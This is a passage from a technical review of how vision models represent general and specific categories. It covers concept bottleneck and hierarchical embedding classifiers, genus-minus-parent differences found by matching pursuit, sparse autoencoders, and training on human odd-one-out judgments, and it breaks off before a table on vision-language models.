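Suppose a kitchen picture scores 0.8 for apples, 0.3 for pears, and 0.1 for the likeliest sub-concept of "no fruit". Then p⁺ is 0.8 and p⁻ is 0.1, so the probability of fruit is ½(0.8 + (1 − 0.1)), or 0.85.

This is the reverse of recognising the genus first, because the probability of fruit depends on having found a particular fruit. The network computes a preliminary embedding for "fruit" before those for apples and pears, but without a probability. The formula also makes unfamiliar members of a broad concept hard to recognise. If the picture shows only a mango, and apples and pears score 0.1 each, the probability of fruit is ½(0.1 + 0.9), or 0.5. A person who has never seen a mango would probably still recognise it as a fruit.

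### How well splitting works

Hill's group tested the sub-concepts by hiding some annotations during training. On CUB, for instance, they labelled wings only as light or dark, then checked whether the network had discovered the actual colours. They scored the match by the chance that a picture with the feature ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Sub-concept score without splitting | Sub-concept score, HiCEM | Accuracy, concept embedding model | Accuracy, same model plus sub-concepts | Accuracy, HiCEM |
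|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of digits | 0.86 | 0.93 | 92% | 93% | 92% |
| Coloured shapes | 0.88 | 0.93 | 89% | 87% | 87% |
| CUB | 0.81 | 0.85 | 76% | 79% | 74% |
| Animals | 0.73 | 0.88 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Computer-generated kitchens | 0.75 | 0.88 | 66% | 66% | 65% |
| ImageNet | – | – | 79% | – | 78% |

Splitting clearly helps the network learn the finer concepts, but the case for the hierarchy is weaker. When Hill's group gave an ordinary concept embedding model the same sub-concepts as extra items in a flat list, the model predicted them just as well as HiCEM on all five datasets. On CUB it was also five points better at naming the species. This flat model is a fairer comparison for HiCEM than the original concept embedding model, though the group correctly emphasises that HiCEM never falls more than two points below the original.

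The way sub-concepts were selected also somewhat inflates their scores. Each autoencoder had room for 12,288 features. For each hidden annotation, Hill's group picked the discovered sub-concept that matched it best, provided the score was above 0.7, and dropped all unmatched sub-concepts before training HiCEM. Someone who used the method because they had no detailed annotations could not do this and would have to look through the features themselves, as Hill's group in effect did on ImageNet, where it relied on a user study.

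### Correcting the network at test time

Named features are useful in practice mainly because a user can correct them. If a bottleneck model has the wing colour wrong, the user changes the score and f computes a new answer. Koh and colleagues simulated such a user on CUB by replacing the model's scores with the true attributes, one group at a time, so that all the wing colours changed together. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several groups had been replaced, partly because the order was random.

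The version whose two parts were trained separately gained the most from corrections, although it was among the least accurate without them. Its f had been trained on true attributes, so corrected attributes matched the inputs it had learned from. With knee X-rays, a version trained mainly to get the final grade right became slightly worse when it received the correct concepts, since correcting a score only works if the score represents the concept it is named after.

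A hierarchy should make corrections more efficient, since one correction can make several others unnecessary. In HIL-CBM, a user who corrects the general class can restrict the specific classifier to that class, so that a picture corrected to "dog" can only be labeled as a breed of dog. Users can also edit the weights. In one example, the network labeled a bell tower "church" because of the concept "a bell", and moving weight from "church" to "bell tower" fixed the mistake. But an edited weight affects every later picture, including churches with bells. Xie's group gives only examples of such corrections and does not measure how often they help.

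HiCEM accepts corrections at both levels. If the user confirms or rejects "fruit", the network uses the "present" or "absent" embedding, respectively, from then on. If the user rejects "apples", the probability of apples becomes 0. In the example with apples at 0.8 and pears at 0.3, recomputing the probability of fruit would then give ½(0.3 + 0.9), or 0.6.

If the user confirms "apples", the network sets apples to 1, marks fruit as present and sets every other fruit to 0. The last step is a mistake when a bowl contains both apples and pears, because it marks the pears as absent. In the tests, correcting sub-concepts mostly improved accuracy, though some corrections had no effect or made the answer slightly worse. On CUB and the kitchen pictures, correcting sub-concepts helped HiCEM more than it helped the flat model with the same sub-concepts.

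Uyterlinde and colleagues get a similar effect without training a hierarchy of their own. They use a vision-language model whose embeddings lie in hyperbolic space, a curved space that has more and more room further from its centre, much as a tree has more and more branches. General concepts lie near the centre. Each concept has a cone that opens outwards, and the concepts inside the cone count as its descendants. The half-angle of the cone is

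ω = arcsin(2K / (√k × r))

where r measures how far the concept is from the centre, k is the curvature of the space and K is a constant. With their settings, a concept at r = 0.27 has a half-angle of about 70 degrees, and one at r = 0.5 about 30 degrees, so more specific concepts cover less. A picture activates a concept only if it falls inside a version of the cone that they have rescaled to fit pictures, and more strongly the deeper inside it lies.

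When a user switches off "Animal", the program also switches off every concept in its cone, including "Dog". If the cones are right, this prevents the program from treating something as a dog but not an animal. Uyterlinde's group set the cones' width using 10,000 pairs of WordNet terms, and the fit was good but far from exact, with a correlation of 0.73. On CIFAR-100, their model reached 72.2%, against 69.5% for a flat label-free model on the same embeddings. For this result, they removed about a fifth of the concepts, those nearest the centre, because terms as general as "object" apply to almost every picture and hardly help to tell classes apart.

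## Can distinguishing features be found as differences between embeddings?

Bottleneck models need a list of features written before training, but subtracting embeddings might make the list unnecessary. If one embedding represents polar bears and another represents bears in general, the first minus the second should leave whatever distinguishes polar bears from other bears. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) presents a classifier, HCEP, built on this idea. HCEP follows the Trento order more closely than HIL-CBM does, because it looks for the differentia only after choosing a genus and removing it from the picture's embedding.

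### Subtracting the genus

HCEP starts with a concept hierarchy, such as WordNet's, and with CLIP's image embeddings. The embedding of a class at the bottom of the hierarchy is the average embedding of its training photographs. The embedding of a more general concept is the average of its children's embeddings. For every concept, HCEP then stores the concept's embedding minus its parent's in a collection called a dictionary. Concepts at the top of the hierarchy have no parent, so their entries are their own embeddings.

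The entries along a path add up to the concept at its end, because everything in between cancels:

polar bear = animal + (bear − animal) + (polar bear − bear)

This has the form of a definition by genus and differentia. A small example with five numbers per embedding, where CLIP has 768, shows how it works:

- animal = (4, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- bear − animal = (0, 2, 0, 0, 0)
- polar bear − bear = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0)

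The sum, (4, 2, 0, 1, 0), is the embedding of "polar bear". Suppose there are two other species, brown bear and black bear, whose differences from "bear" also have length 1 and use only the last two numbers. The three differences point 120 degrees apart, so they add up to zero, as they must if "bear" is the average of its species.

Averaging also determines what a difference can mean. With n sibling classes,

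child − parent = (n − 1)/n × (child − average of its siblings)

so "polar bear minus bear" really compares polar bears with the other bears in the dataset. If the other bears were white too, whiteness would drop out of the difference. This is how a differentia should behave if its job is to separate a thing from its contrast set, but it also means that adding one new species of bear changes the differentiae of all the others.

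### Why the differences should be at right angles

Nguyen and colleagues list two geometric conditions that make the right path easy to find. The first is that children cluster around their parent and are separate from other branches. Each concept has a cone containing its descendants, as in Uyterlinde's hyperbolic model, and the cones of siblings must not overlap. In the example, each bear species lies 13 degrees from "bear", while another child of "animal" might lie 46 degrees from "bear". At that angle, two cones with a half-angle of 13 degrees would be well separated.

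The second condition is that each difference is at right angles to the parent:

(child − parent) · parent = 0

The dot product multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. For "bear" and "polar bear" this gives 4×0 + 2×0 + 0×0 + 0×1 + 0×0 = 0. Because the result is zero, making a bear more of a polar bear does not change its "bear" part.

The embedding space needs enough dimensions to fit the right angles. By the group's formula, a tree with L levels and b children per concept needs at least L + b − 1 dimensions, which is five for three levels and three children. WordNet, with 14 levels and up to 25 children per concept, needs at least 38, so CLIP has plenty of dimensions.

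The second condition comes from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), which examines when a direction in a model's embedding space stands for "animal" and nothing else. Moving in that direction should make animal words more likely without making "cat" more likely relative to "dog", since otherwise the direction would partly mean "cat". A language model scores each possible next word by the dot product of the text's embedding with the word's vector. All animal words must therefore have the same dot product with the "animal" direction, so the difference between any two of their vectors must be at right angles to it. Park's group proved that, if such vectors exist, the difference between a child concept's vector and its parent's is also at right angles to the parent's.

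They tested the theory on Gemma-2B, using 593 groups of nouns and 364 groups of verbs from WordNet. For each group, they estimated a vector from 70% of the words and checked it on the other 30%. Those words had values near 1 on the vector, as predicted, and random words had values near 0. When they shuffled the word vectors, the pattern disappeared.

Other researchers have questioned what the right angles show. The LessWrong post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reports that they appear practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler explanation. They observed that words close together in WordNet also tend to occur near each other in text, and that this tendency falls off roughly exponentially with distance in the tree. From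 this alone they derived the embeddings that word2vec, an early method for embedding words, should produce. The main directions in these embeddings separate animals from plants first, and then birds from fish and flowers from trees. Differences between children and parents are nearly at right angles to the parents, much as they are in Gemma. A network could therefore have this geometry because of which words appear together, without any mechanism for reasoning from genus to species.

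Nguyen's group looked for the same geometry in CLIP's image embeddings. Most branches of the ImageNet tree were tightly clustered, and the differences were nearly perpendicular to their parents. Most directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to each other, but random pairings were further from a right angle, so the number of dimensions alone does not explain the result.

But much of the result follows from the averaging. The differences of a parent's children add up to zero, so their dot products with the parent also add up to zero. Three children might have dot products of 3, −1 and −2, for example, which average to 0. The average would be 0 even if the "children" were randomly chosen photographs, so only the spread around zero, not the average, can count as evidence about CLIP.

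### Finding the path

To classify a photograph, HCEP has to work out which entries of the dictionary add up to its embedding. This is a problem in sparse coding, which describes a signal as a combination of a few entries from a long list. If x is the embedding, D the dictionary and z the list of coefficients, sparse coding minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λ × (number of coefficients that are not zero)

The first term is the error, and λ sets the price of using another entry.

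Trying every combination would take far too long, so a standard method called orthogonal matching pursuit picks one entry at a time. It finds the entry whose direction best matches the embedding, calculates how much of that entry to use, and subtracts that amount. Then it finds the entry that best matches the remainder. After each choice, it recalculates the coefficients of all the entries chosen so far to minimize the error.

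HCEP adds the restriction that only children of the last chosen concept are candidates for the next step. Take a photograph with the embedding (4.1, 1.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1), which is close to "polar bear" but not exactly on it:

| Step | Best match | Coefficient | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | animal | 4.1/4 = 1.025 | (0, 1.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) |
| 2 | bear − animal | 1.9/2 = 0.95 | (0, 0, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) |
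| 3 | polar bear − bear | 0.9/1 = 0.9 | (0, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1) |

A perfect polar bear would have three coefficients of 1. The final remainder has a length of 0.14, about 3% of the embedding's length, so the path accounts for almost all of the embedding. Recalculating the coefficients changes nothing here because the entries are at right angles to each other, but it would change them slightly with real embeddings.

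The restriction matters most at the third step. Suppose the dictionary also contains "yacht minus boat", which points in much the same direction as the remainder because yachts are often white too. Ordinary matching pursuit might then describe the photograph as an animal, a bear and a yacht, but HCEP can't, because a yacht is not a kind of bear. Nguyen's group proved a general version of this point. The usual guarantee that matching pursuit finds the right entries depends on the strongest wrong candidate, and removing candidates can't make the strongest wrong one any stronger. The proof assumes the search has been on the right path so far.

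HCEP uses beam search, which keeps several partial paths at once, because a search that followed only one path could not recover from a wrong choice at the top of the hierarchy. At each step it extends all the paths and keeps those with the smallest remainders. In the example, "bear" leaves a remainder of length 0.91 after the second step, while the next-best child of "animal" might leave 1.83. A beam of two would keep both, and drop the second path later if its children also fitted badly.

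The published algorithm can choose the wrong child when a concept has exactly two children, because it ranks candidates by the size of their match and ignores the sign. If brown and polar bears were the only bears, their differences from "bear" would be exact opposites, (0, 0, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), and would match the remainder equally well in size. Using 0.9 of "polar bear minus bear" or −0.9 of "brown bear minus bear" would leave the same remainder, so beam search couldn't choose between them either. Higher up the tree, the wrong branch's children would probably fit badly and reveal the mistake, but the last level has no children to try. Ranking by the signed match would fix this.

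The mistake might not show up in the accuracy figures, because HCEP passes the coefficients to a linear classifier instead of reading the class off the end of the path. The classifier could learn that a negative coefficient for brown bear means a polar bear. HCEP would then classify the image correctly even though its explanation named the wrong species.

HCEP also assumes that every photograph belongs to a class at the bottom of the tree. It has no equivalent of the Trento program's rejection threshold, which lets that program stop at "stringed instrument" when no class below it fits. The group suggests that a large remainder could flag unusual pictures.

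### How well it finds WordNet's path

Nguyen and colleagues measure the path with precision and recall. Precision is the share of the chosen entries that are on the correct path, and recall is the share of the correct path that the method found. For a polar bear, the path "animal, bear, yacht" would score two thirds on both. When WordNet gives a concept more than one parent, the closest valid path counts as correct.

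They first tried the search on artificial data, a tree with seven levels, three children per concept and 2,187 classes at the bottom. HCEP's search had better precision and recall than ordinary matching pursuit. The test is a useful check on the algorithm, but it favors the method because they generated the data to have the geometry the method assumes.

For the tests on photographs, they compared HCEP with four other methods that start from the same CLIP embeddings:

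- ordinary matching pursuit with the same dictionary
- a concept bottleneck model trained to score all the entries at once
- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which picks the class with the closest average embedding and gives no explanation
- a hierarchical nearest-neighbour classifier, which picks the closest child at each level of the tree

| Dataset | Source of the tree | Levels | Paths kept | HCEP's precision and recall | HCEP's accuracy |
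|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | a language model | 5 | 16 | highest | similar to the others |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | WordNet | 4 | 8 | highest | similar to the others |
| ImageNet, few pictures per class | WordNet | 14 | 32 | highest | highest of the methods that give explanations |

HCEP did best relative to the other methods when training pictures were scarce. With 25 pictures per ImageNet class, it beat every other method that gives explanations, on both accuracy and the path. This is probably because a dozen pictures are enough for a usable average, whereas a bottleneck model has to learn a separate scorer for each entry. The advantage in precision and recall also held with 12 pictures per class when the group replaced CLIP with SigLIP, a similar model from Google.

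The comparison with ordinary matching pursuit is a little one-sided, because HCEP can only return paths that exist in the tree and the score rewards such paths. If HCEP mistakes one breed of dog for another, most of its path is still correct. HCEP also beat the hierarchical nearest-neighbour classifier, which has the same advantage, but it's less clear why. HCEP subtracts each genus before it looks for the next feature, but it also keeps up to 32 paths while the nearest-neighbour classifier follows one. Precision rose as the group widened the beam from 1 to 32, so some of the gain comes from the wider search. A nearest-neighbour classifier with the same beam would have shown how much the subtraction adds.

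The comparison omits an even simpler competitor, which would pick a class with the plain nearest-neighbour classifier and then look up the class's ancestors in WordNet. Whenever the class was right, the entire path would be right too. Xie's group found something similar with HIL-CBM, whose specific classifier was the better predictor of the general class. The lookup program would never use the genus, yet it might score as well as HCEP. High precision and recall therefore show that a path agrees with WordNet, but not that the model needed the general steps to reach its answer.

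There is a stronger case that HCEP needed distinguishing features than that HIL-CBM did, because HIL-CBM's two classifiers run in parallel, while HCEP can choose "polar bear minus bear" only after it has chosen "bear". If HCEP had taken the "bird" branch and stayed there, it could not have reached "polar bear", however strongly it detected white fur.

WordNet's path may not be the one a user wants. In WordNet, a polar bear is a bear, a carnivore, a placental mammal, a mammal, a vertebrate, a chordate and an animal. Most people would give only "bear" and "animal" as reasons. The "correct" path for CIFAR-100 comes from a tree generated by a language model, which Nguyen's group concedes may contain inconsistencies. In each case, HCEP is given the same tree that is later used to score its answers.

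### Hierarchies that nobody supplied

A network might also develop features for general kinds by itself. Olson, Hinck and colleagues looked for such features in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders, the tool Hill's group used to split concepts, on DINOv2, a vision model from Meta that learns from pictures without labels. For each feature, they took the ImageNet classes that activated it and found the smallest WordNet group containing all of them. The feature's coverage is the share of classes in that group that activate it.

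At layer 24 of the network's 40, most features responded either to one class or to many unrelated ones. One responded to seven kinds of bird, a coverage of 12%. By layer 36, 90 features responded to more than one class and had full coverage, including features for woodwind instruments, warships, and sharks and rays. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applied the same measure to DINOv2 and found that such features fit WordNet's groups far better than random directions do, so the fit is not due to chance.

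Still, 90 features are less than 1% of the 12,288 in each autoencoder, and a feature can easily cover a whole group when the group is tiny. The whale feature, for instance, only had to respond to orcas and grey whales. These features also correspond to genera. A feature for woodwind instruments would help with the first half of a definition of "flute", but it wouldn't distinguish a flute from an oboe.

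Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built matching pursuit into an autoencoder called MP-SAE. It also picks one feature at a time and subtracts it, but it learns its dictionary from the data and is not given a tree. Each remainder is at right angles to the feature just subtracted, which should encourage the network to learn general features before refinements. On an artificial tree with 20 concepts, ordinary sparse autoencoders tended to merge child concepts into their parents, while MP-SAE recovered both the levels and the similarities between siblings, as long as the siblings were not too alike. On four real vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2, it reconstructed embeddings more accurately than other autoencoders that used the same number of features.

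However, better reconstruction doesn't mean that the features form a hierarchy. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) checked this for six kinds of autoencoder. It linked two features as parent and child if the parent was usually active whenever the child was. This produced no links for MP-SAE on CLIP. The paper explains that MP-SAE's training makes similar features less likely to be active together. This makes sense if subtracting one feature leaves little for the other to explain. Linking features by similarity instead did produce a hierarchy, but it had little meaning.

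Most of the other autoencoders produced only two levels. One produced more and sensibly divided birds into kinds, and chickens into roosters, hens and eggs. It also placed angels under birds, presumably because of their wings, and grouped swimming pools with billiard tables under "pool". The "pool" grouping probably comes from CLIP's training on captions, since the two share a word but look nothing alike.

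MP-SAE and HCEP both work by repeated subtraction, but only HCEP reliably produces a sensible tree, most likely because it was given one.

### Does the difference mean "white fur"?

A path through WordNet lists the categories an object belongs to, but not the features that distinguish each category from its parent. Nguyen's group interprets the difference vector "polar bear minus bear" as white fur. To label these vectors, they asked GPT-5 to describe how each child in the tree differs from its parent, and embedded all the descriptions with CLIP. For each difference vector, they found the ten closest descriptions and had GPT-5 summarise them in a phrase.

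For the polar bear, all ten descriptions mention white. They include "pure white fluffy coat", "white plumage in winter season" and "white cue ball". A cue ball has nothing to do with bears, so its appearance is evidence that the vector is related to whiteness. The summary reads "thick matte white fur blending with snow", although none of the ten descriptions mentions snow. The closest is "white fur blending with surroundings". GPT-5 was given the names of the child (polar bear) and the parent (bear) in its prompt, so the snow may well come from the name "polar bear" and not from the vector.

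Other examples are closer to circular. The descriptions nearest to "basket minus container" include "stacked woven baskets" and "plastic shopping baskets". They show that the vector points towards baskets, which was already clear from how the group computed it. The summary is "open-top woven or perforated sides with handles". This is a good differentia for a basket, but GPT-5 could have written it without seeing the vector.

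The deeper problem is that a difference between averages contains everything that differs on average. Photographs of polar bears have more snow, ice and sea in them than photographs of other bears, so the vector includes these as well as the fur. Suppose the difference has length 1 and consists of 0.6 in a "white fur" direction and 0.8 in a "snow" direction at right angles to it. A polar bear on grass has the fur without the snow, so its coefficient is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Leaving aside its own distinguishing features, a brown bear on snow gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so it would score higher than the polar bear on the feature meant to distinguish polar bears.

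## Can human similarity judgments teach a network human levels of category?

HCEP uses CLIP's embeddings unchanged. Another method retrains the network until the distances between its embeddings match human similarity judgments. This changes the whole embedding space at once and adds no named concepts.

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used human similarity judgments to try to teach networks human levels of category. They did this because they had found that networks capture the similarity between close relatives, such as breeds of dog, much better than broad relations, such as the one between a dog and a fish, which look different but are both animals. In one standard classifier, the representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

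### Choosing the odd one out

The method uses a psychology task in which a person sees three pictures and chooses the one least like the other two. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, where both people and networks choose the cake. When the pictures show a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish, but most vision networks choose the cat because the networks rely more on features such as background colour and texture.

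A network makes the choice through its embeddings. The similarity s of two pictures is the dot product of their embeddings, and the odd one out is the picture that isn't in the most similar pair. A softmax turns the three similarities into probabilities:

p(starfish is odd) = exp(s_fox,cat) / (exp(s_fox,cat) + exp(s_fox,starfish) + exp(s_cat,starfish))

Suppose the similarities are 1 for fox and cat, 2 for fox and starfish, and 0 for cat and starfish. The network then gives the cat a 67% probability of being the odd one out, the starfish 24% and the fox 9%.

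### A teacher and its students

A public dataset called THINGS contains 4.7 million of these choices, made by 12,340 people, but they cover only 1,854 pictures. When Muttenthaler's group trained networks on THINGS directly, the networks overfitted. In almost every setting, they became worse than before at learning ImageNet classes from a single example. The group therefore used the human choices to train one network as a teacher for the others:

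1. Fit the teacher. The group took SigLIP and replaced each of its embeddings x with Wx + b, learning only W and b from the human choices. A penalty keeps W close to a simple rescaling, so that near neighbours stay near each other.
2. Label new triplets. The group sorted ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures into 500 clusters using the teacher's embeddings. It then drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for the three possible answers.
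3. Train the students. The group adjusted all the weights of other networks until their probabilities resembled the teacher's.

The first and third steps use the same kind of loss, averaged over the triplets:

L = Σ p × ln(p / q)

The sum runs over the three possible answers, where p is the target probability and q is the network's. In the first step, p comes from a statistical model that estimates how people would have divided their votes, because each recorded response is a single choice. In the third step, p comes from the teacher. The students' loss has an extra term, λ‖θ − θ₀‖², which keeps their weights θ close to the original weights θ₀ so that the new training doesn't erase what they have already learned.

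If the target is 80% for the starfish and 10% each for the fox and the cat, the network in the example has a loss of 0.77. If training swaps its first two similarities, so that the fox is closer to the cat than to the starfish, the loss falls to 0.07. After training, the students were also less certain about the triplets that took people longer to answer.

### Agreement at three levels

To test the students, the group collected a new dataset called Levels, in which 473 people judged triplets of ImageNet pictures. The three pictures came from three different categories, from the same category, or two from one category and one from another. The longer preprint of the paper, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), lists the results for seven students. The table gives their average agreement with the majority of people, in per cent. Guessing would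 score 33%.

| Pictures in the triplet | Before training | After training by an ordinary SigLIP | After training by the human-taught SigLIP | One person with the majority of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From three categories | 44.5 | 54.7 | 67.5 | 61.9 |
| All from one category | 51.6 | 57.6 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| Two from one category, one from another | 86.7 | 91.4 | 93.8 | 89.2 |

Accuracy improved the most on broad comparisons, as the group had predicted. The largest student rose from 35.5%, barely better than guessing, to 68.6%. The human judgments account for more than half of the average gain on broad comparisons, but only about a third in the other two rows. The rest came from copying SigLIP, which was already stronger than most of the students.

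Before this training, the networks also fell well short of human agreement on pictures from the same category (first column), which casts some doubt on the idea that networks are good at judging fine similarity. They were good at spotting the picture from a different class, which is close to what ordinary classifier training rewards.

A network can score above the human figure without understanding human categories better than people do. If 60% of people favour one answer, a typical person agrees with it 60% of the time, but a program that always gives that answer will match the majority of five people more often than that. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading vision-language model of 2025, is a more useful comparison, and it scored 61.3% on the broad triplets. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports a separate test of nine networks retrained in this way,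 whose agreement with human choices rose from 48.0% to 57.9%.

The embeddings moved roughly in line with a concept hierarchy. Pictures from the same basic-level category moved closer together, pictures that shared only a more general category moved somewhat closer, and pictures from different general categories moved apart. Lizards, for example, ended up near other animals. The student models learned this without a tree or class labels, although the triplets were drawn from clusters, which strongly indicated which pictures belong together.

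### Recognising unfamiliar members of a category

The BREEDS tests come closest to measuring whether a network has learned a genus. A simple classifier on top of the network learns "dog" from some breeds, such as Dalmatians and schnauzers, and then has to recognise others, such as poodles and German shepherds. Retraining improved every student on all four tests. Even SigLIP improved when the group trained it on the triplets that its human-taught version had labelled, and some students overtook it on one test. The group takes this as a sign that the human judgments mattered more here than SigLIP's own ability.

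Evidence from other tests is more mixed. When networks had to learn classes from one example each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 cases, and DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate on pet breeds. But Muttenthaler and colleagues found that most of the improvement also appeared with ordinary SigLIP as the teacher, and that the human judgments added a small but statistically significant amount.

On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points on average and by up to 9.5. The average gains were only 1.8 points on blurred or noisy pictures and 1.4 on drawings and other renditions, and the SigLIP students became slightly worse on both. For the newer SigLIP 2, retraining made little difference to robustness or reduced it, so the method may help stronger networks less.

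### Likeness depends on the comparison

In all of these networks, two pictures have the same similarity whatever else is in view, but human judgments of similarity change with context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The paper's fixed model chose the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. But when people saw a picture of a deer as the context, they chose the canoe, because the other two pictures contain animals.

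Their method lets the context picture c change the similarity of pictures i and j:

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the embeddings, and A_c is a matrix that a small network computes from the context picture. It makes some directions in the embedding space count for more and others for less. For instance, suppose each embedding has one number for "animal" and one for "vehicle":

- dog = (1, 0)
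- canoe = (0, 1)
- cart = (0.6, 0.8)

With equal weights, the cart's similarity is 0.6 to the dog and 0.8 to the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If the deer raises the weight of "animal" to 1.5 and lowers that of "vehicle" to 0.5, the similarities become 0.9 and 0.4, and the canoe is the odd one out.

Born's group tested this on six networks, three of them already retrained by Muttenthaler's method. The retrained DINOv2 matched 57.7% of human choices. Further training on the new task without the context raised this to 59.8%, and adding the context raised it to 68.7%. The context added 7 to 10 percentage points for all six networks.

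Part of this gain may have a simpler explanation. People in the original experiment saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and selected the two most like it. Born's group derived the odd-one-out answers from these choices by combining the two selected pictures with one of the rejected pictures and counting the rejected picture as the odd one out. A program could therefore do well by choosing whichever picture is least like the central one, without comparing the three with each other. The study doesn't include such a program, and its two comparison models never use the central picture.

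The basic point still holds, and it matters for distinguishing features, which also depend on what an object is compared with. A network with fixed similarities gives the number of strings the same weight whether it compares a koto with a guitar or with a car.

Born's method could in principle raise that weight when all the alternatives are stringed instruments, but the experiment did not test this. The deer made a shared category count for more, which is closer to choosing a genus than to finding a differentia. Finding a differentia would require a context of sibling classes and more weight on whatever separates them. Born's group used a single context picture and excluded triplets in which two pictures came from the same ImageNet class.

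Researchers can also name the relevant feature in words. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, collected about a million votes on which of three pictures was the odd one out in a particular respect, such as colour, pose or background. The answer often changed with the respect. Even the strongest vision-language models they tested often gave different answers from people, though training a model on the votes narrowed the gap considerably. A named respect is more like a differentia than a matrix is, but someone has to specify which respect the model should use.

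### The same answer for different reasons

If a network's similarity judgments match people's, this is evidence that it shares their categories, but not that it relies on the same features. A network can place a wolf nearer to a dog than to a car without being able to give a reason. If the task is to pick the odd one out of the three, "car" is the right answer whether the network relied on fur, four legs or a grassy background.

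The loss cannot distinguish between those reasons, because it depends only on dot products. Suppose one number in the embedding stands for "animal" and another for "grass". The wolf and the dog have a similarity of 4 whether they are both at (2, 0) or both at (0, 2). Rotating all the embeddings together also leaves every dot product unchanged, so the similarities alone can't determine which direction means "has fur". They also can't determine which of two concepts is more general, since a wolf is as similar to a dog as a dog is to a wolf.

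Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, found that people and networks make the same choices for different reasons. A set of 68 properties, or dimensions, best explained people's choices, and a set of 70 best explained those of VGG-16, an older image classifier. People's choices depended mostly on what things are, such as whether they are food, while the network's depended more on appearance, such as being round or green, or on a mixture of the two.

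They then removed the dimensions one at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. In a sizable share of cases, the person and the network chose the same picture because of different dimensions. Even dimensions that seemed to match could differ in meaning. One that represented string-like things for people also included other objects for the network, possibly because they were thin and curved. A recogniser that used such a dimension to identify stringed instruments would sometimes identify them correctly by features other than their strings.

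VGG-16 was not trained on human judgments. Retraining a network on them might make both its answers and the reasons for them more like people's. Some indirect evidence supports this. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared six vision networks and found that those with more human-like broad categories also had internal features that people could locate and describe more easily. Agreement with people on finer similarities showed no such relationship. But this is a correlation across only six networks, and the study did not retrain any of them to see whether their features became clearer.

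To see what the human judgments had changed, Muttenthaler's group compared two student models, one taught by the SigLIP trained on human judgments and the other by the ordinary SigLIP. They found pairs of same-class pictures on which the students disagreed most about similarity, and asked 49 people to rate how similar the pairs were. The ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the first student's similarities and −0.12 with the second's, which seemed to depend more on colour and style.

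However, the instructions favoured the first student because they told people to judge the content and ignore superficial visual features. Ignoring those features is reasonable when deciding whether two pictures both show a bear, but a differentia may be one of them. A network that learned to ignore colour would be better at recognising bears in general and worse at telling a polar bear from a brown one.

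## Do general vision-language models agree with themselves from general to specific?

General vision-language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, answer questions about pictures in ordinary text. Unlike HCEP or HIL-CBM, they have no built-in tree and no separate outputs for general and specific classes. They may still have learned a hierarchy from their training data, and asking about the same photograph at several levels is a simple way to test this. A model that recognises an anemone fish should also recognise it as a fish and a vertebrate.

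### Scoring a whole path

Hierarchical consistent accuracy, or HCA, is the share of images for which a model is right at every level of the hierarchy:

HCA = (1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ correct(i, j)

N is the number of images, and correct(i, j) is 1 if the model's answer for image i at level j is right and 0 if it is wrong. For each image, the product over the levels is 1 if the model is right at every level and 0 otherwise.

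Suppose a model is right 90% of the time at each of six levels. If its errors are independent, it gets 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of the paths right. With four levels it would get 66%, so scores for hierarchies of different depths are hard to compare. If the errors aren't independent, HCA for six levels can range from 40%, when no image has more than one error, to 90%, when all the errors fall on the same images.

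HCA can't exceed accuracy at the most specific level, the "leaf" of the tree, because every path includes its leaf. It measures correctness as well as consistency. A model that mistook every koto for a guitar, but correctly called each one a stringed instrument and a musical instrument, would never contradict itself and would still score zero on kotos. Dividing HCA by leaf accuracy gives the share of correctly identified leaves for which the model also got every higher level right, which is a better guide to whether the model agrees with itself.

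### A million questions

*The LLM Bottleneck* (Tan, Qing and Gong, 2025) measures this with about one million four-choice questions. They cover six hierarchies: animals and plants from iNaturalist, a website where people post photographs of wild organisms; the birds of CUB; the animals and the artefacts of ImageNet; and food. Each question covers one level of a hierarchy, and its wrong options are the three incorrect labels at that level that SigLIP rated most similar to the photograph. For example, the options for an albatross at the order level were Anseriformes, Pelecaniformes, Procellariiformes and Podicipediformes.

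The table gives leaf accuracy and then HCA, both in per cent, from the paper's 2026 revision. BioCLIP2 is a CLIP-type model that specialises in living things. The number at the end of each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

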